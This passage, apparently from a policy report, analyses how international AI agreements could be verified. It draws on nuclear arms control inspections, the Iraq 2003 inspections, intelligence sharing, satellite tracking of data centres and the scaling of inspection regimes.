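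These restrictions apply to international inspectors, which is evidence against the idea that the United States would be relaxed about showing its secrets to an inspectorate. A decade earlier, Washington had accepted tightly defined visits by Soviet officers to missile sites. The difference may be that the INF Treaty let Americans inspect Soviet sites in return, while the IAEA offered the United States no comparable view of a rival's weapons.

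### Searching private companies

The American constitution complicates both models. Its Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches, and the Supreme Court applies it to businesses as well as homes. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the court held that a government safety inspector needed a warrant to enter the non-public parts of a business whose owner objected. The inspector could get one without evidence of a crime by showing that the government had chosen the business under a neutral plan.

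When the Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention, it required a warrant for any inspection the owner of a site refused. An administrative warrant, which is easier to get, is enough for a routine inspection, but a challenge inspection needs a criminal search warrant, so a judge must be persuaded that there is probable cause. The accusing state's only evidence might be secret intelligence that it would not want to show to an American court. If the judge refused the warrant, the United States could breach the treaty.

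The same problem would arise at an AI company's data centre, whether the visitors were Chinese officials or international staff. The court allows searches without a warrant in a few closely regulated industries, but in 2015 it listed only four: selling alcohol, dealing in firearms, mining and running a scrapyard for cars. Congress could probably write an administrative warrant into an AI agreement, so routine visits look feasible, but surprise visits based on suspicion would be harder. The INF Treaty and New START largely avoided the issue because they covered military bases and the factories of defence contractors, over which the government had far more control.

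China's government could order a company to admit inspectors with little risk that a court would block the order. Even if an agreement gave both countries equal inspection rights, Chinese inspectors in the United States might therefore get slower access than American inspectors in China, which is the kind of inequality Russia cited in 2022.

### Political positions in 2026

Trump objects to "globalist regulation" mainly because of who would judge and who would make the rules. In September 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for a single set of global principles and standards for AI during a visit to the UN General Assembly. Trump dismissed worldwide regulation as a "globalist scheme", according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* reports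 that Burnham still plans to make the subject the main focus of Britain's presidency of the G20 group of large economies.

Beijing is more supportive of international institutions, at least in principle. Its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative supports a body within the UN framework, and in July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. But the 2023 text calls for respect for national sovereignty, and neither proposal offers to let inspectors into Chinese data centres. Supporting an organisation that sets principles commits China to very little on granting access or revealing secrets.

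The most direct evidence of how Washington regards foreign access is the White House's request in September that OpenAI and Anthropic not give their newest models to Britain's AI Security Institute until the US government had tested them. The institute is a government body of a US ally, and it tests advanced models before release under voluntary arrangements with developers. According to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*, an American official said the administration wanted to make sure US systems were secure first. Anthropic did not give the institute Claude Mythos 5.1, though the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

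The Trump administration reversed the request in October after lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, the Telegraph reported. American developers can again give the institute early access, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

The reversal suggests that Washington can tolerate the exposure when the tester is a close ally and the arrangement is voluntary. The institute could not demand a model or declare anyone in breach, so Washington gave up little control over judgement or rules. Even so, the White House wanted to see the models first. Chinese inspectors would face much stronger resistance, and an international team with Chinese members might too. Business Standard reports that earlier in 2026 the US government blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national, which would include almost all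 of an international inspectorate's staff.

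## Whose findings are believed

A state gives up sovereignty in return for evidence about its rival, and the value of that evidence depends partly on who believes it. People who call a verification system credible may mean that it detects violations well, or that it leaves the government relying on it convinced enough to act. Or they may mean that it convinces third parties, such as allies, neutral governments and foreign publics, who did not collect the evidence and may never see most of it.

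A verification system can detect a violation without producing a finding that other countries trust. The United States detected Russia's 9M729 missile and was sure enough of its evidence to leave the INF Treaty, but it had no neutral finding to show anyone who doubted it. How much that matters depends on who has to impose the penalty. If the only penalty for breaking a compute ceiling is that the other side stops complying too, Washington has to convince only itself that China has cheated. If the penalty is that other countries stop selling China advanced chips, or the machines that make them, Washington has to convince their governments as well.

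### Why people might believe a neutral body

The usual argument for an inspectorate is that it has less motive to accuse than a rival state does. A rival can gain even from a false accusation, so outsiders discount its claims. Thompson (2006), in *Coercion Through IOs*, developed a version of this argument to explain why powerful states that could use force alone often go to an international organisation first.

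Thompson calls an organisation neutral if its members' preferences are diverse and representative of the wider world. He borrowed the idea from research on committees in the US Congress. The rest of Congress learns very little when a committee approves a policy that all its members already favour, but much more when the committee has members on both sides of the question. For the same reason, a coalition of like-minded states provides little information when it endorses the country that assembled it. The UN Security Council's approval is more informative because it requires nine of fifteen votes and no veto from any of the five permanent members, who often disagree.

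Foreign leaders and publics learn different things when a powerful state goes through the Security Council. Thompson assumes that leaders already know a good deal about security matters and mostly want to know what the state intends. A state that accepts the Council's delay, bargaining and scrutiny shows that its aims are limited, since a more aggressive state would not accept them. The public knows less and has little reason to study the subject, so it uses the organisation's endorsement as a shortcut. In a January 2003 poll that Thompson cites, two-thirds of Canadians said they would believe the UN over the Bush administration if the two disagreed about Iraq's weapons.

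His main case is the Gulf War of 1990–91, in which the United States obtained a series of Security Council resolutions before it fought, and almost forty countries sent personnel. The case is better evidence about approval for a war than about inspectors' findings, because Iraq's invasion of Kuwait was clear without an inspection. The Security Council is also a group of governments, while an inspectorate's staff are not supposed to represent their own countries. The theory applies to inspectors only if no single member can decide what they write.

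However, members can capture an inspectorate. Governments choose its head and fund it, and some have tried to use its staff for their own ends. American intelligence penetrated the UN inspection teams in Iraq in the 1990s, and Iran now accuses the IAEA's director general of helping its enemies. Real capture is compatible with Thompson's theory, which predicts that people will trust an organisation less as its membership becomes less representative. False allegations of capture are harder to reconcile with the theory. A state that expects a bad report has a strong motive to make them, and outsiders can seldom check whether they are true.

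The diverse membership that makes an organisation believable may also make its reports vaguer. Thompson lists the bargaining needed to reach a common position as a drawback of working through an organisation. If the United States, China and a dozen other governments all have to approve a text, they are likely to settle on wording that each can interpret as it likes. This is a bigger problem for boards that seek consensus than for staff who report on their own authority.

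### Accusing and clearing

An example with invented numbers shows how much motive matters. Suppose outside observers think there is a 10 per cent chance that a state has secretly broken a compute ceiling. A rival state would have a 90 per cent chance of accusing it if it were guilty and a 50 per cent chance if it were innocent. For an inspectorate, the chances would be 70 per cent if the state were guilty and 5 per cent if it were innocent.

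In 1,000 such cases, 100 states are guilty and 900 are innocent. The rival accuses 90 of the guilty and 450 of the innocent, so only 90 of its 540 accusations are true, or about 17 per cent. The inspectorate accuses 70 of the guilty and 45 of the innocent, so 70 of its 115 accusations are true, or about 61 per cent. The general rule, known as Bayes' theorem, is easiest to use with odds:

odds of guilt after a report = odds before × (chance of that report if guilty ÷ chance of that report if innocent)

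The odds of a violation start at 1 to 9. An accusation from the rival multiplies them by 0.9 ÷ 0.5 = 1.8, and one from the inspectorate multiplies them by 0.7 ÷ 0.05 = 14.

Although the inspectorate's accusations are more convincing on these numbers, the rival's silence is better evidence of innocence. The rival stays silent about 10 guilty states and 450 innocent ones, so a state it doesn't accuse has a 2.2 per cent chance of being guilty. The inspectorate stays silent about 30 guilty states and 855 innocent ones, so the chance is 3.4 per cent. A rival that would make an accusation on almost any evidence, but hasn't made one, has probably found nothing. This is one reason it is reassuring that Washington never accused Russia of exceeding New START's limits, even after relations had collapsed.

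The rival's advantage in clearing depends on how many violations the inspectorate misses. If the inspectorate caught more than 81 per cent of them, with the same rate of false accusations, its silence would be more reassuring than the rival's. The example also assumes that the rival reports what it finds. A government may keep quiet to protect a spy or to save a treaty it values, which makes its silence less reassuring.

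The results change if the inspectorate is biased against the accused state, or too timid to accuse anyone without overwhelming proof:

| Who reports | Accuses if guilty | Accuses if innocent | Chance of guilt after an accusation | Chance of guilt after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival | 0.9 | 0.5 | 17% | 2.2% |
| Inspectorate | 0.7 | 0.05 | 61% | 3.4% |
| Biased inspectorate | 0.8 | 0.4 | 18% | 3.6% |
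| Timid inspectorate | 0.3 | 0.01 | 77% | 7.3% |

The biased inspectorate's accusations are hardly better evidence than the rival's. People should believe the timid inspectorate when it accuses a state. But it misses seven violations in ten, so its silence barely lowers the original 10 per cent probability of a violation. An inspectorate that protected the accused state would produce much the same pattern as a timid one.

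An inspectorate for AI could probably keep false accusations rare when counting chips, but judging whether a model had failed a safety test would be harder. If the ordinary inspectorate wrongly accused 20 per cent of innocent states instead of 5 per cent, its accusation would raise the chance of guilt to only 28 per cent.

### Iraq in 2002 and 2003

Before the Iraq War, observers disagreed about the starting odds and about how reliable the inspectors were, but the example leaves out both disagreements.

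UN inspectors returned to Iraq on 27 November 2002 after four years away. The IAEA, led by Mohamed ElBaradei, looked for nuclear work. The UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), a newer body led by the Swedish diplomat Hans Blix, looked for chemical and biological weapons and banned missiles. According to a UN summary on the New Zealand news site Scoop, UNMOVIC had made more than 550 inspections at about 350 sites by the end of February, all without notice and almost always with prompt access.

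The IAEA's findings became firmer as the inspections went on. In January ElBaradei expected to give credible assurance "within the next few months" that Iraq had no nuclear weapons programme, according to UN News' *IAEA chief* (2003). On 7 March he told the UN Security Council's *4714th meeting* (2003) that his staff had carried out 218 inspections at 141 sites and found "no evidence or plausible indication" of a revived programme. They had concluded that aluminium tubes Iraq tried to import were unlikely to be for centrifuges, despite some governments' suspicions, and that documents describing a uranium deal between Iraq and Niger were not authentic.

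Blix was more guarded. On 14 February he said that UNMOVIC had found only a small number of empty chemical munitions, but that many banned items were "not accounted for", according to UN News' *No illicit weapons found so far but more 'credible' proof from Iraq* (2003). The Iraq Inquiry, Britain's official investigation of the war, says he added that these items might not exist, though Iraq still had to provide evidence. Iraq said it had destroyed weapons on its own in 1991, but produced few documents to prove this. In March, Blix's *Oral introduction of the 12th quarterly report of UNMOVIC* (2003) reported no evidence so far of the mobile or underground weapons plants that intelligence agencies had described. He said the main remaining tasks would take months.

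Governments on both sides of the argument found support in the inspectors' reports. Germany's foreign minister, Joschka Fischer, pointed to the progress and saw no need for a second resolution. The American secretary of state, Colin Powell, held up a 167-page UNMOVIC paper on unresolved questions, in which he counted nearly 30 cases of Iraq refusing to give credible evidence for its claims. He gave less weight to findings that cleared Iraq, recalling that in 1991 the IAEA had been days away from concluding that Iraq had no nuclear programme. Vice President Dick Cheney told NBC on 16 March, three days before the war began, that ElBaradei "frankly, is wrong" and that the IAEA had "consistently underestimated or missed" what Iraq was doing, according to a transcript reproduced in Media Matters' *NBC's O'Donnell allowed Cheney to mislead on CIA Iraq intelligence* (2006).

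The inspectors were right. After the invasion, a US-led team called the Iraq Survey Group searched the country and concluded that Iraq had abandoned its nuclear programme and destroyed its chemical and biological stockpiles by December 1991. It found no evidence that Iraq had revived the programmes before the war, the Los Angeles Times (2004) reported. Cheney had already acknowledged that he was wrong to claim Iraq had reconstituted nuclear weapons, according to the Los Angeles Times (2003). The survey group's finding was easier to believe because the group belonged to the side that had every reason to want weapons found.

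Bayes' theorem helps explain why the UN inspectors changed so few minds in Washington. Suppose an official was 90 per cent sure that Iraq had a banned programme. If he thought the inspectors were as good as the inspectorate in the example, their failure to find one should have lowered his confidence only to 74 per cent. If he thought, as Cheney seemed to, that they usually missed what Iraq was doing, and expected them to catch only three violations in ten, his confidence should have fallen only to 87 per cent. An observer who was 10 per cent sure at the start would have taken the same reports as near-proof that Iraq had no such programme.

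This explanation may be too generous to the Bush administration, which also wanted Saddam Hussein gone for other reasons. Cheney's appeal to the IAEA's record was also weak, because the inspectors of the 1980s had seen only declared facilities, while those of 2003 could arrive unannounced anywhere in the country. Powell's argument about the burden of proof was better. The Security Council had demanded immediate, unconditional and active cooperation, and Blix agreed that Iraq's had not been immediate. Powell therefore thought that Iraq had to prove it had disarmed, and that the inspectors did not have to find anything. An AI agreement would need to settle the burden of proof in advance, for instance by stating what happens if a developer cannot produce the records of a large training run.

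The inspectors did accuse Iraq on one subject, its Al Samoud 2 missile, and Iraq accepted the finding. Iraq had claimed that the missile stayed within the permitted range, but a panel of international experts calculated that it did not. By 7 March Iraq had destroyed 34 of the missiles under UNMOVIC's supervision. But the threat of invasion probably influenced Iraq more than the panel's neutrality did.

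The inspectors' reports may have carried more weight outside Washington. The Security Council did not authorise the war, and Thompson notes that the United States later struggled to get other countries to help with peacekeeping and reconstruction. Many governments had other grounds for opposing the war, so it is hard to tell how much the inspectors influenced either outcome. Cheney himself later relied on the IAEA when he discussed Iran's nuclear programme. In Iran Watch's *Meet the Press Interview with Dick Cheney, US Vice President (Excerpts)*, he calls it a body that "most people wouldn't question". Its neutrality had become useful to him because its findings now counted against a state he distrusted.

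Even a finding that most governments believe may not lead to action. *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* (Wasil, 2024) concludes from the cases of Iran, Syria and Russia that enforcement still depends on the major powers. In Iraq, by contrast, a major power acted against the evidence, and the inspectors could not stop it.

### A record with no known major failures

Cheney judged the inspectors by their record. The most favourable reading of that record comes from Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, a study that predates the RAND paper on AI agreements. He found "zero known major failures" in the strongest widely used verification system for each of three types of nuclear treaty:

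- For treaties against the spread of nuclear weapons, he chose comprehensive safeguards combined with the Additional Protocol.
- For treaties between Washington and Moscow, he chose the inspections and data exchanges under the INF Treaty, START I and New START.
- For bans on nuclear tests, he chose the International Monitoring System, a network of about 300 sensor stations that listen for explosions and sample the air.

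He defined a failure as a serious violation that the system did not detect. States had made at most a few known attempts at serious violations under each system, and the system had detected all of them.

Choosing the strongest systems leaves out the ones that failed. Iraq, Iran, Libya and Syria all built secret nuclear facilities under comprehensive safeguards without the Additional Protocol, and the IAEA did not notice. Baker reports these failures and adds that no state has acquired nuclear weapons while it was a party to the NPT. But a system that governments strengthened after a failure, as they did after Iraq, will naturally have a shorter and cleaner record than the one it replaced.

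The strongest systems have also faced few tests. Baker calls the Additional Protocol "nearly untested" against secret weapons work, because no state is known to have tried to build or run a secret plant for making nuclear material while applying it. The protocol may deter cheating, or states planning to cheat may avoid signing it. The one partial exception is Iran, where inspectors acting partly on tips from other governments found uranium particles at three suspected sites. Baker counts this as a success, although it was unclear how long after the work the IAEA discovered it.

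The treaties between Washington and Moscow have also led to only one allegation of a serious secret violation, over the 9M729 missile. Baker tentatively concludes that American monitoring was adequate, especially the satellites and other national technical means, so intelligence deserves more credit for this success than inspectors do. With only one known attempt under each system, catching both proves little. Two systems that each caught seven violators in ten would have about an even chance of catching both (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49). The sensor network did better, detecting all six of North Korea's known nuclear tests, but North Korea announced those tests itself.

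Nobody can count the violations that stayed secret, but Baker gives some reasons to think there were few. States usually want nuclear weapons for deterrence or prestige, which requires others to know about them, and new leaders sometimes reveal what their predecessors hid. These reasons are weaker for AI. A government could use a secretly trained model for research or hacking without announcing it, and might lose much of its advantage if it did.

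Baker's claim also covers only nuclear treaties, so it excludes the chemical weapons that Syria hid from the OPCW. It covers only detection, so the INF Treaty counts as a success even though the violation ended it. For AI, the weaker systems that he set aside may be the better guide, because every strong system grew out of a weaker predecessor and a first AI inspectorate would have no predecessor. Drawing on this history, Baker recommends beginning with an incomplete system but giving it enough legal authority from the start to close its gaps quickly once governments are willing, without waiting for each state to ratify an addition like the Additional Protocol.

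## National intelligence as evidence, and the states that lack it

A government that collects evidence through the national technical means Baker credits finds it convincing, but other governments may have no way to check it. That has shaped how treaties and inspectorates use such evidence.

### Treaties that protect satellites

In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed two agreements that provided for no on-site inspection. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited defences against missiles, and the SALT I Interim Agreement froze the number of long-range missile launchers. Each side would check the other mainly by satellite, and both agreements protected this monitoring. Under the Interim Agreement, reprinted by the Aerospace Corporation (2021), neither party could interfere with the other's national technical means of verification or use "deliberate concealment measures"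 that impeded verification. However, neither had to change its current construction practices. A shipyard that had always built submarines under a roof could keep doing so, but adding a roof to hide the work would have been a breach.

The arms control analyst Michael Krepon calls these the first arms control agreements to protect monitoring satellites. They covered only methods consistent with "generally recognized principles of international law", a description that fits a satellite in orbit much better than an agent who bribes an engineer. A government could still act on what its agents told it, but the other side could still arrest those agents.

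Later treaties made more things visible. SALT II, signed in 1979 but never ratified, prohibited encrypting missile-test telemetry where that would impede verification. START I banned nearly all such encryption and made the parties exchange recordings of the telemetry. Under the INF Treaty, the United States could ask the Soviet Union up to six times a year to open the roofs of shelters for a permitted type of mobile missile and move the missiles outside, where satellites could photograph them.

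These clauses suited two states with comparable satellites. Each could check on the other without sharing its pictures or revealing how sharp they were. Each also relied on satellites that the other might be able to disable, so both benefited about equally from the promise not to interfere. A country with no satellites would have gained very little from that promise.

The two sides also didn't have to convince anyone else. According to the CIA's *SALT II*, there was no impartial judge over the parties, so verification was meant to protect the benefits of the agreement, "not to win technical, legal points". In 1983 American satellites found a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, where the ABM Treaty did not allow one. The Soviet Union insisted that it was for tracking objects in space, and did not admit the violation until 1989.

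The last clause of this kind between Washington and Moscow lapsed with New START in February 2026, as Wilson points out in *A New Era*. If an early-warning satellite now stops working properly, analysts could suspect that an attack is under way, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits?*. The Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections Without Inspectors* proposes an interim agreement that would restore the clause. Instead of allowing on-site visits, the two countries would expose their weapons to each other's satellites.

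### What inspectorates do with members' secrets

The IAEA has no spy satellites or agents, so it relies on its members for intelligence. In North Korea, its own samples had already shown that the country's declaration was wrong, and American satellite images suggested where the missing evidence might be. The images showed two sites at the Yongbyon nuclear complex that looked like nuclear waste stores, and images from different dates showed North Korea disguising one of them. In February 1993 the IAEA showed the images to its Board in a closed session. North Korea objected to the use of intelligence from a hostile state, but the Board gave it a month to admit inspectors to both sites. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the NPT instead. The images probably persuaded the Board more easily because the IAEA's own samples supported them.

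The IAEA had much less evidence to work with when the United States began showing it documents about Iran's past weapons work in 2005. The documents, which reportedly came from a laptop smuggled out of Iran, described tests with high explosives and a redesign of a missile's nose cone, apparently to hold a nuclear warhead. Iran called them forgeries. The IAEA had received much of the material only in electronic form and did not have permission to give Iran copies, so it was asking Iran to answer evidence that Iran could not examine properly. Mohamed ElBaradei, who led the agency until 2009, doubted that anyone had shown the documents to be genuine.

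Under his successor, Yukiya Amano, the IAEA reported in 2011 that its information was "overall, credible". By then more than ten governments had contributed, and the agency had made its own inquiries. In 2015 it concluded that Iran had run a coordinated effort relevant to a nuclear explosive until the end of 2003, with some work continuing later. An archive that Israel seized in Tehran in 2018 appeared to support much of this, though Iran rejected that too. The uranium particles that inspectors later found at undeclared sites are better evidence than any of the papers, because the IAEA collected and analysed them itself. The agency can also recognise forged documents, as it showed with the papers on Iraq and Niger.

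In Iraq, intelligence also flowed in the other direction. The UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), which the Security Council created in 1991 to find and destroy Iraq's banned weapons, borrowed most of its inspectors from governments. The United States also lent it a U-2 spy plane with American pilots. Iraqi security units kept moving documents and equipment ahead of the inspectors, so UNSCOM began intercepting the units' radio traffic. Interception was a reasonable way to find concealed weapons, but the same units guarded Saddam Hussein. In January 1999, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the operation to collect information for its own purposes.

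UNSCOM's inspectors had left Iraq the previous month, just before American and British air strikes, and Iraq never let them return. The Security Council replaced UNSCOM with UNMOVIC, whose inspectors were UN employees. Its head, Hans Blix, accepted tips from governments but refused to give them information from inspections in return. This protected the host country better but gave governments less reason to help.

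Acton (2014), in *International Verification and Intelligence*, considers sharing intelligence critical to effective verification, though he accepts that it is risky both for the agencies that supply the intelligence and for the inspectorates that receive it. The North Korean case supports his view, since the IAEA could not tell from its measurements alone where to look.

### The disclosure dilemma

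A government that discovers a violation may want others to know but fear revealing how it found out. If it publishes an intercepted call, for example, the people it was listening to will stop using that line. In *The Disclosure Dilemma*, Carnegie and Carson (2019) argue that an international body can ease this problem if it can analyse the intelligence and act on it without exposing the source. Their argument depends on the body's ability to keep a secret, whereas the usual case for international organisations is that they make information public.

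Carnegie and Carson tested the argument on all known cases of nuclear proliferation, using new data on when states disclosed intelligence. They found that as the IAEA became better at protecting secrets, its members shared more intelligence with it and the number of undeclared nuclear facilities fell. The effect on sharing is easier to believe than the effect on facilities. The IAEA gained stronger inspection powers after the Gulf War, and the end of the Cold War changed many governments' reasons for wanting a weapon, so better secrecy was only one of several possible causes of that decline.

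Secrecy also gives the best-informed members some influence over the inspectorate, because they choose which leads to pass on. Carnegie and Carson, in *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare*, argue that states publicise violations selectively, partly because exposing many of them can weaken a rule by showing how often others break it. States may be just as selective in what they tell inspectors privately. An AI inspectorate that got most of its leads from the United States could learn a great deal about Chinese data centres and almost nothing about American ones, even if every lead was accurate. It would need leads from both countries, or enough access of its own to notice what neither had reported.

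### States that cannot check an accusation

Most governments have to take a great power's evidence on trust. In February 2003 Colin Powell showed the Security Council two satellite images of Taji, an Iraqi munitions site, and said Iraq was clearing out chemical weapons before an inspection. Nine days later Blix told the Council that the images were taken several weeks apart and that the reported movement of munitions could just as easily have been routine. Few Council members had satellite images of their own, so most had to choose between Powell's interpretation and Blix's.

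France had proposed a remedy in 1978, an international satellite monitoring agency that would supply information to all its members. UN experts reported in 1981 that it was feasible. The agency could start by analysing images from other countries' satellites, then build its own receiving stations, and finally launch its own satellites. The experts put the cost at well under one per cent of the world's military spending. The United States and the Soviet Union, which already had their own satellites and little reason to help other countries see what they could, both opposed the idea, and nobody built the agency.

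Commercial satellites have since supplied part of what France wanted. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, images cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre, and some lower-resolution ones are free. A small country can therefore afford to check a particular site, if it has people who can interpret the images. But satellite companies depend on governments for licences and contracts. In March 2025 the United States suspended Ukraine's access to commercial images provided through an American government programme. A country that wanted to check an American accusation might lose access in the same way.

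The organisation set up for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has a better arrangement. Its sensor stations send their readings to a data centre in Vienna, and every member can get both the raw data and the centre's analysis. If the United States says a tremor was a nuclear test, another government can have its own seismologists check the data. The organisation leaves members to decide whether an event was a test.

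Under that treaty, a member may still use national intelligence to support a request for an on-site inspection, which needs 30 of the 51 votes on the executive council. China objected during the negotiations that few countries could gather such intelligence. The treaty has not taken effect, so no member has been able to make a request.

A sensor network for AI would be harder to build. Seismologists can detect the shock from an underground explosion thousands of kilometres away, but no comparable signal leaves a data centre. A shared system would therefore have to rely on satellites or on instruments inside the host's buildings.

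### What satellites show of a data centre

The research organisation Epoch AI runs the most ambitious public effort to track AI data centres. It covers nearly 100 sites, mostly in the United States, whose computers can draw about 15 gigawatts in total. Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates that these sites held 46 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity on 3 December 2026, though the true share could be between 30 and 79 per cent.

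Its analysts usually learn of a site from news reports, company statements or other databases, and then look for it in satellite images. Cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation together distinguish a modern AI data centre from a warehouse. Since nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, the cooling equipment also indicates how much computing the site can support:

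power for computers = capacity of each cooling unit × number of units ÷ an allowance for other heat

To get the number of chips, the analysts divide the result by the power that each chip and its supporting equipment need. They believe their power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 per cent of the time. Errors can be larger, as when they mistook one type of cooling unit for another at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin and got 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size.

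Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) applies the method to a Chinese site in Inner Mongolia. Workers began clearing the land in October 2023. By June 2025 the first building seemed to be running, because the images showed coloured streaks where cooling fans were turning. Parked cars helped to date the opening of another building. By August 2026 the site had an estimated 170 megawatts of power for computers and computing capacity equivalent to 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips.

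Colossus 2, a site in Memphis belonging to Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, has the most computing capacity of any data centre that Epoch AI covers, equal to about 1.1 million H100s. Horinger has about 18 per cent of Colossus 2's power but only 7 per cent of its computing capacity, because Huawei's chips do less computing per watt. An observer who could measure the power but guessed the wrong chip would badly misjudge the site's computing capacity. Satellite images don't show the chips, so Epoch AI has to infer the type from company disclosures and from which chips were available at the time.

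Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, thought satellites were unlikely to distinguish AI data centres from others. The work on Horinger is somewhat more encouraging, because Epoch AI's analysts judged that two of the campus's three zones had enough cooling for AI and the third did not.

Satellite images can also expose false statements. In April 2025 the developer of a data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, announced that its steel structure was complete. The Federation of American Scientists found that an image from earlier that month showed unfinished foundations, and that the steel was only nearing completion in August. But the Federation considers satellite images poorly suited to finding unknown data centres or monitoring what they do once they are running.

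### Hidden sites and missing chips

A country breaking a compute ceiling would probably use a smaller or better-hidden site. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates that satellites can usually find a data centre with the equivalent of 10,000 H100s, which draws about 10 megawatts, if nobody has tried to hide it. A site a tenth that size can use cooling equipment like that of ordinary commercial buildings, and one with 100 H100s fits in a shipping container. The paper estimates that even a site with between 10,000 and 100,000 H100s could escape notice if its owner were hiding it. The 10,000 figure rests on a single public study, and intelligence agencies may do better.

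At 40 per cent of a rated speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second each, 10,000 chips would take about 290 days to perform 10²⁶ operations, the ceiling in the earlier example, and 100,000 chips would take about 29 days. A ceiling at that level could therefore be evaded at a site that satellites might miss.

Sales records offer another way to look for hidden sites. Koopmanschap and Barten start from Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million advanced AI chips, 15.7 million of which Epoch had traced to the companies that own them. They expect further work could trace many of the rest but would still leave around a million unaccounted for. That would be enough for a hundred sites of 10,000 chips, although many of the missing chips probably belong to small firms with nothing to hide.

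New chips are easier to follow because few companies can make them. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures almost all of the most advanced processors, three firms in South Korea and the United States make the specialised memory, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced chip-printing machines. The United States and its partners can therefore learn a lot about what China buys abroad, though they know less about the chips it makes itself.

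China also has advantages. It can photograph American sites with its own satellites, and much of what the images don't show is public. American companies need air quality permits for their backup generators, and the applications often list the equipment and include building plans. Permit publication varies from place to place, so American analysts can't count on finding the same documents for a site in China and might need human sources for that information.

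Most other countries have neither advanced satellites nor a place in the chip supply chain. They can buy satellite images and read Epoch AI's estimates, so they have a better chance of checking a claim about a large data centre than they had of checking what Powell said about his pictures of Taji, but they would have little chance of checking a claim about a small, hidden one.

### What nobody can see from outside

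The United States and China both have good satellites, so a non-interference clause would suit them much as it suited the Cold War rivals. A ban on deliberate concealment would need more care. An exception for current construction practices would cover China's many indoor substations and Amazon's standard data centres, which can hold tens of thousands of chips with no obvious cooling equipment outside. The two governments would therefore have to agree on which equipment must stay visible.

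Even a perfect view of the building would not reveal whether the chips inside were training a model or running one for customers. Epoch AI often can't tell which company is using a site, because rental agreements are secret.

Outside observation is therefore most useful for checking a register of large data centres. For a compute ceiling, it can only set an upper limit on how much computing a site might have done, and that limit is too high to be much help. At the speeds assumed above, Colossus 2 could perform 10²⁶ operations in under three days. Satellite observation could not show whether a country had kept to the ceiling or broken it many times over, and it would reveal even less about whether a deployed model had passed its safety tests.

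An insider or an intercepted message could reveal what a computation was for. Baker and colleagues think such intelligence can feasibly be gathered without the other side's cooperation, but is harder for third parties to verify. If Washington relied on one engineer's word to accuse China of a secret training run, it could not name the engineer, and Beijing would deny the charge. Other governments could confirm from satellite images that the data centre existed, but China might never have disputed that.

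## From two parties to many

An AI agreement between the United States and China would involve a single pair of states inspecting each other. Each new member would have to pair with every existing one, so the number of pairs among n states is

n(n − 1) ÷ 2

Ten states form 45 pairs, and the 193 members of the United Nations form 18,528. An international inspectorate needs only one relationship with each member. The table compares the two models. For reciprocal inspection, it assumes that every state could make New START's eighteen visits a year to each of the others. For an inspectorate, it assumes eighteen visits a year to each state.

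| States | Pairs | Visits a year, reciprocal | Visits a year, inspectorate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 36 | 36 |
| 10 | 45 | 1,620 | 180 |
| 30 | 435 | 15,660 | 540 |
| 193 | 18,528 | 667,008 | 3,474 |

If 193 states inspected each other, each would host more than nine foreign teams a day. The inspectorate's total of 3,474 is close to the number of field activities that the IAEA reported for 2024. Under reciprocal inspection among ten states, nine governments would also each reach their own conclusion about the tenth, with nobody to reconcile those conclusions.

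These figures exaggerate the problem because they assume that every state has something worth inspecting and that every other state wants to inspect it. For AI, only the states with a lot of compute would need frequent visits.

### Where the compute is

According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, customs records suggest that 72 per cent of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including chips that China makes itself. An earlier Epoch AI count found that Germany, Japan and France, traditional leaders in high-performance computing, had marginal shares of AI computing by May 2025.

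China's share is hard to estimate. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million Nvidia H100 chips into the country by the end of 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's compute. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its figures for Chinese systems as lower bounds.

Even so, inspectors could probably cover about four-fifths of the world's AI compute by visiting two countries. The other fifth still matters under a compute ceiling. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the world's total at 17.1 million H100-equivalents, so a country with one per cent of it would have 171,000. If those chips worked together at the speed assumed earlier, they would reach 10²⁶ operations in about 17 days. A country with 1,000 such chips would need almost eight years. An agreement could therefore impose little on most countries, but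 it would have to include some with only a small share of the world's compute and provide a way to detect when another country was catching up with them.

### What past treaties chose

The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026) at Uppsala University in Sweden has catalogued 128 arms control agreements. Its separate verification dataset covers only about a quarter of them and lists 99 mechanisms from treaties concluded between 1959 and 2015. In *Who Watches?*, Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues sorted these mechanisms by who does the checking. The parties check each other under 58 of the 61 mechanisms in bilateral treaties (95 per cent), but under only 53 per cent of those in multilateral treaties. Bodies that the treaty created do the checking under another 26 per cent of the multilateral mechanisms, and existing outside bodies under the remaining 21 per cent.

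*How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, analyzes the same data but gives the number of treaties as 33, while Chennery and colleagues give 31. *Trust but Quantify*, by Wan, Miars and colleagues (2026), also gives 31, so that is probably the right figure. The discrepancy doesn't affect the percentages, which are based on counts of mechanisms.

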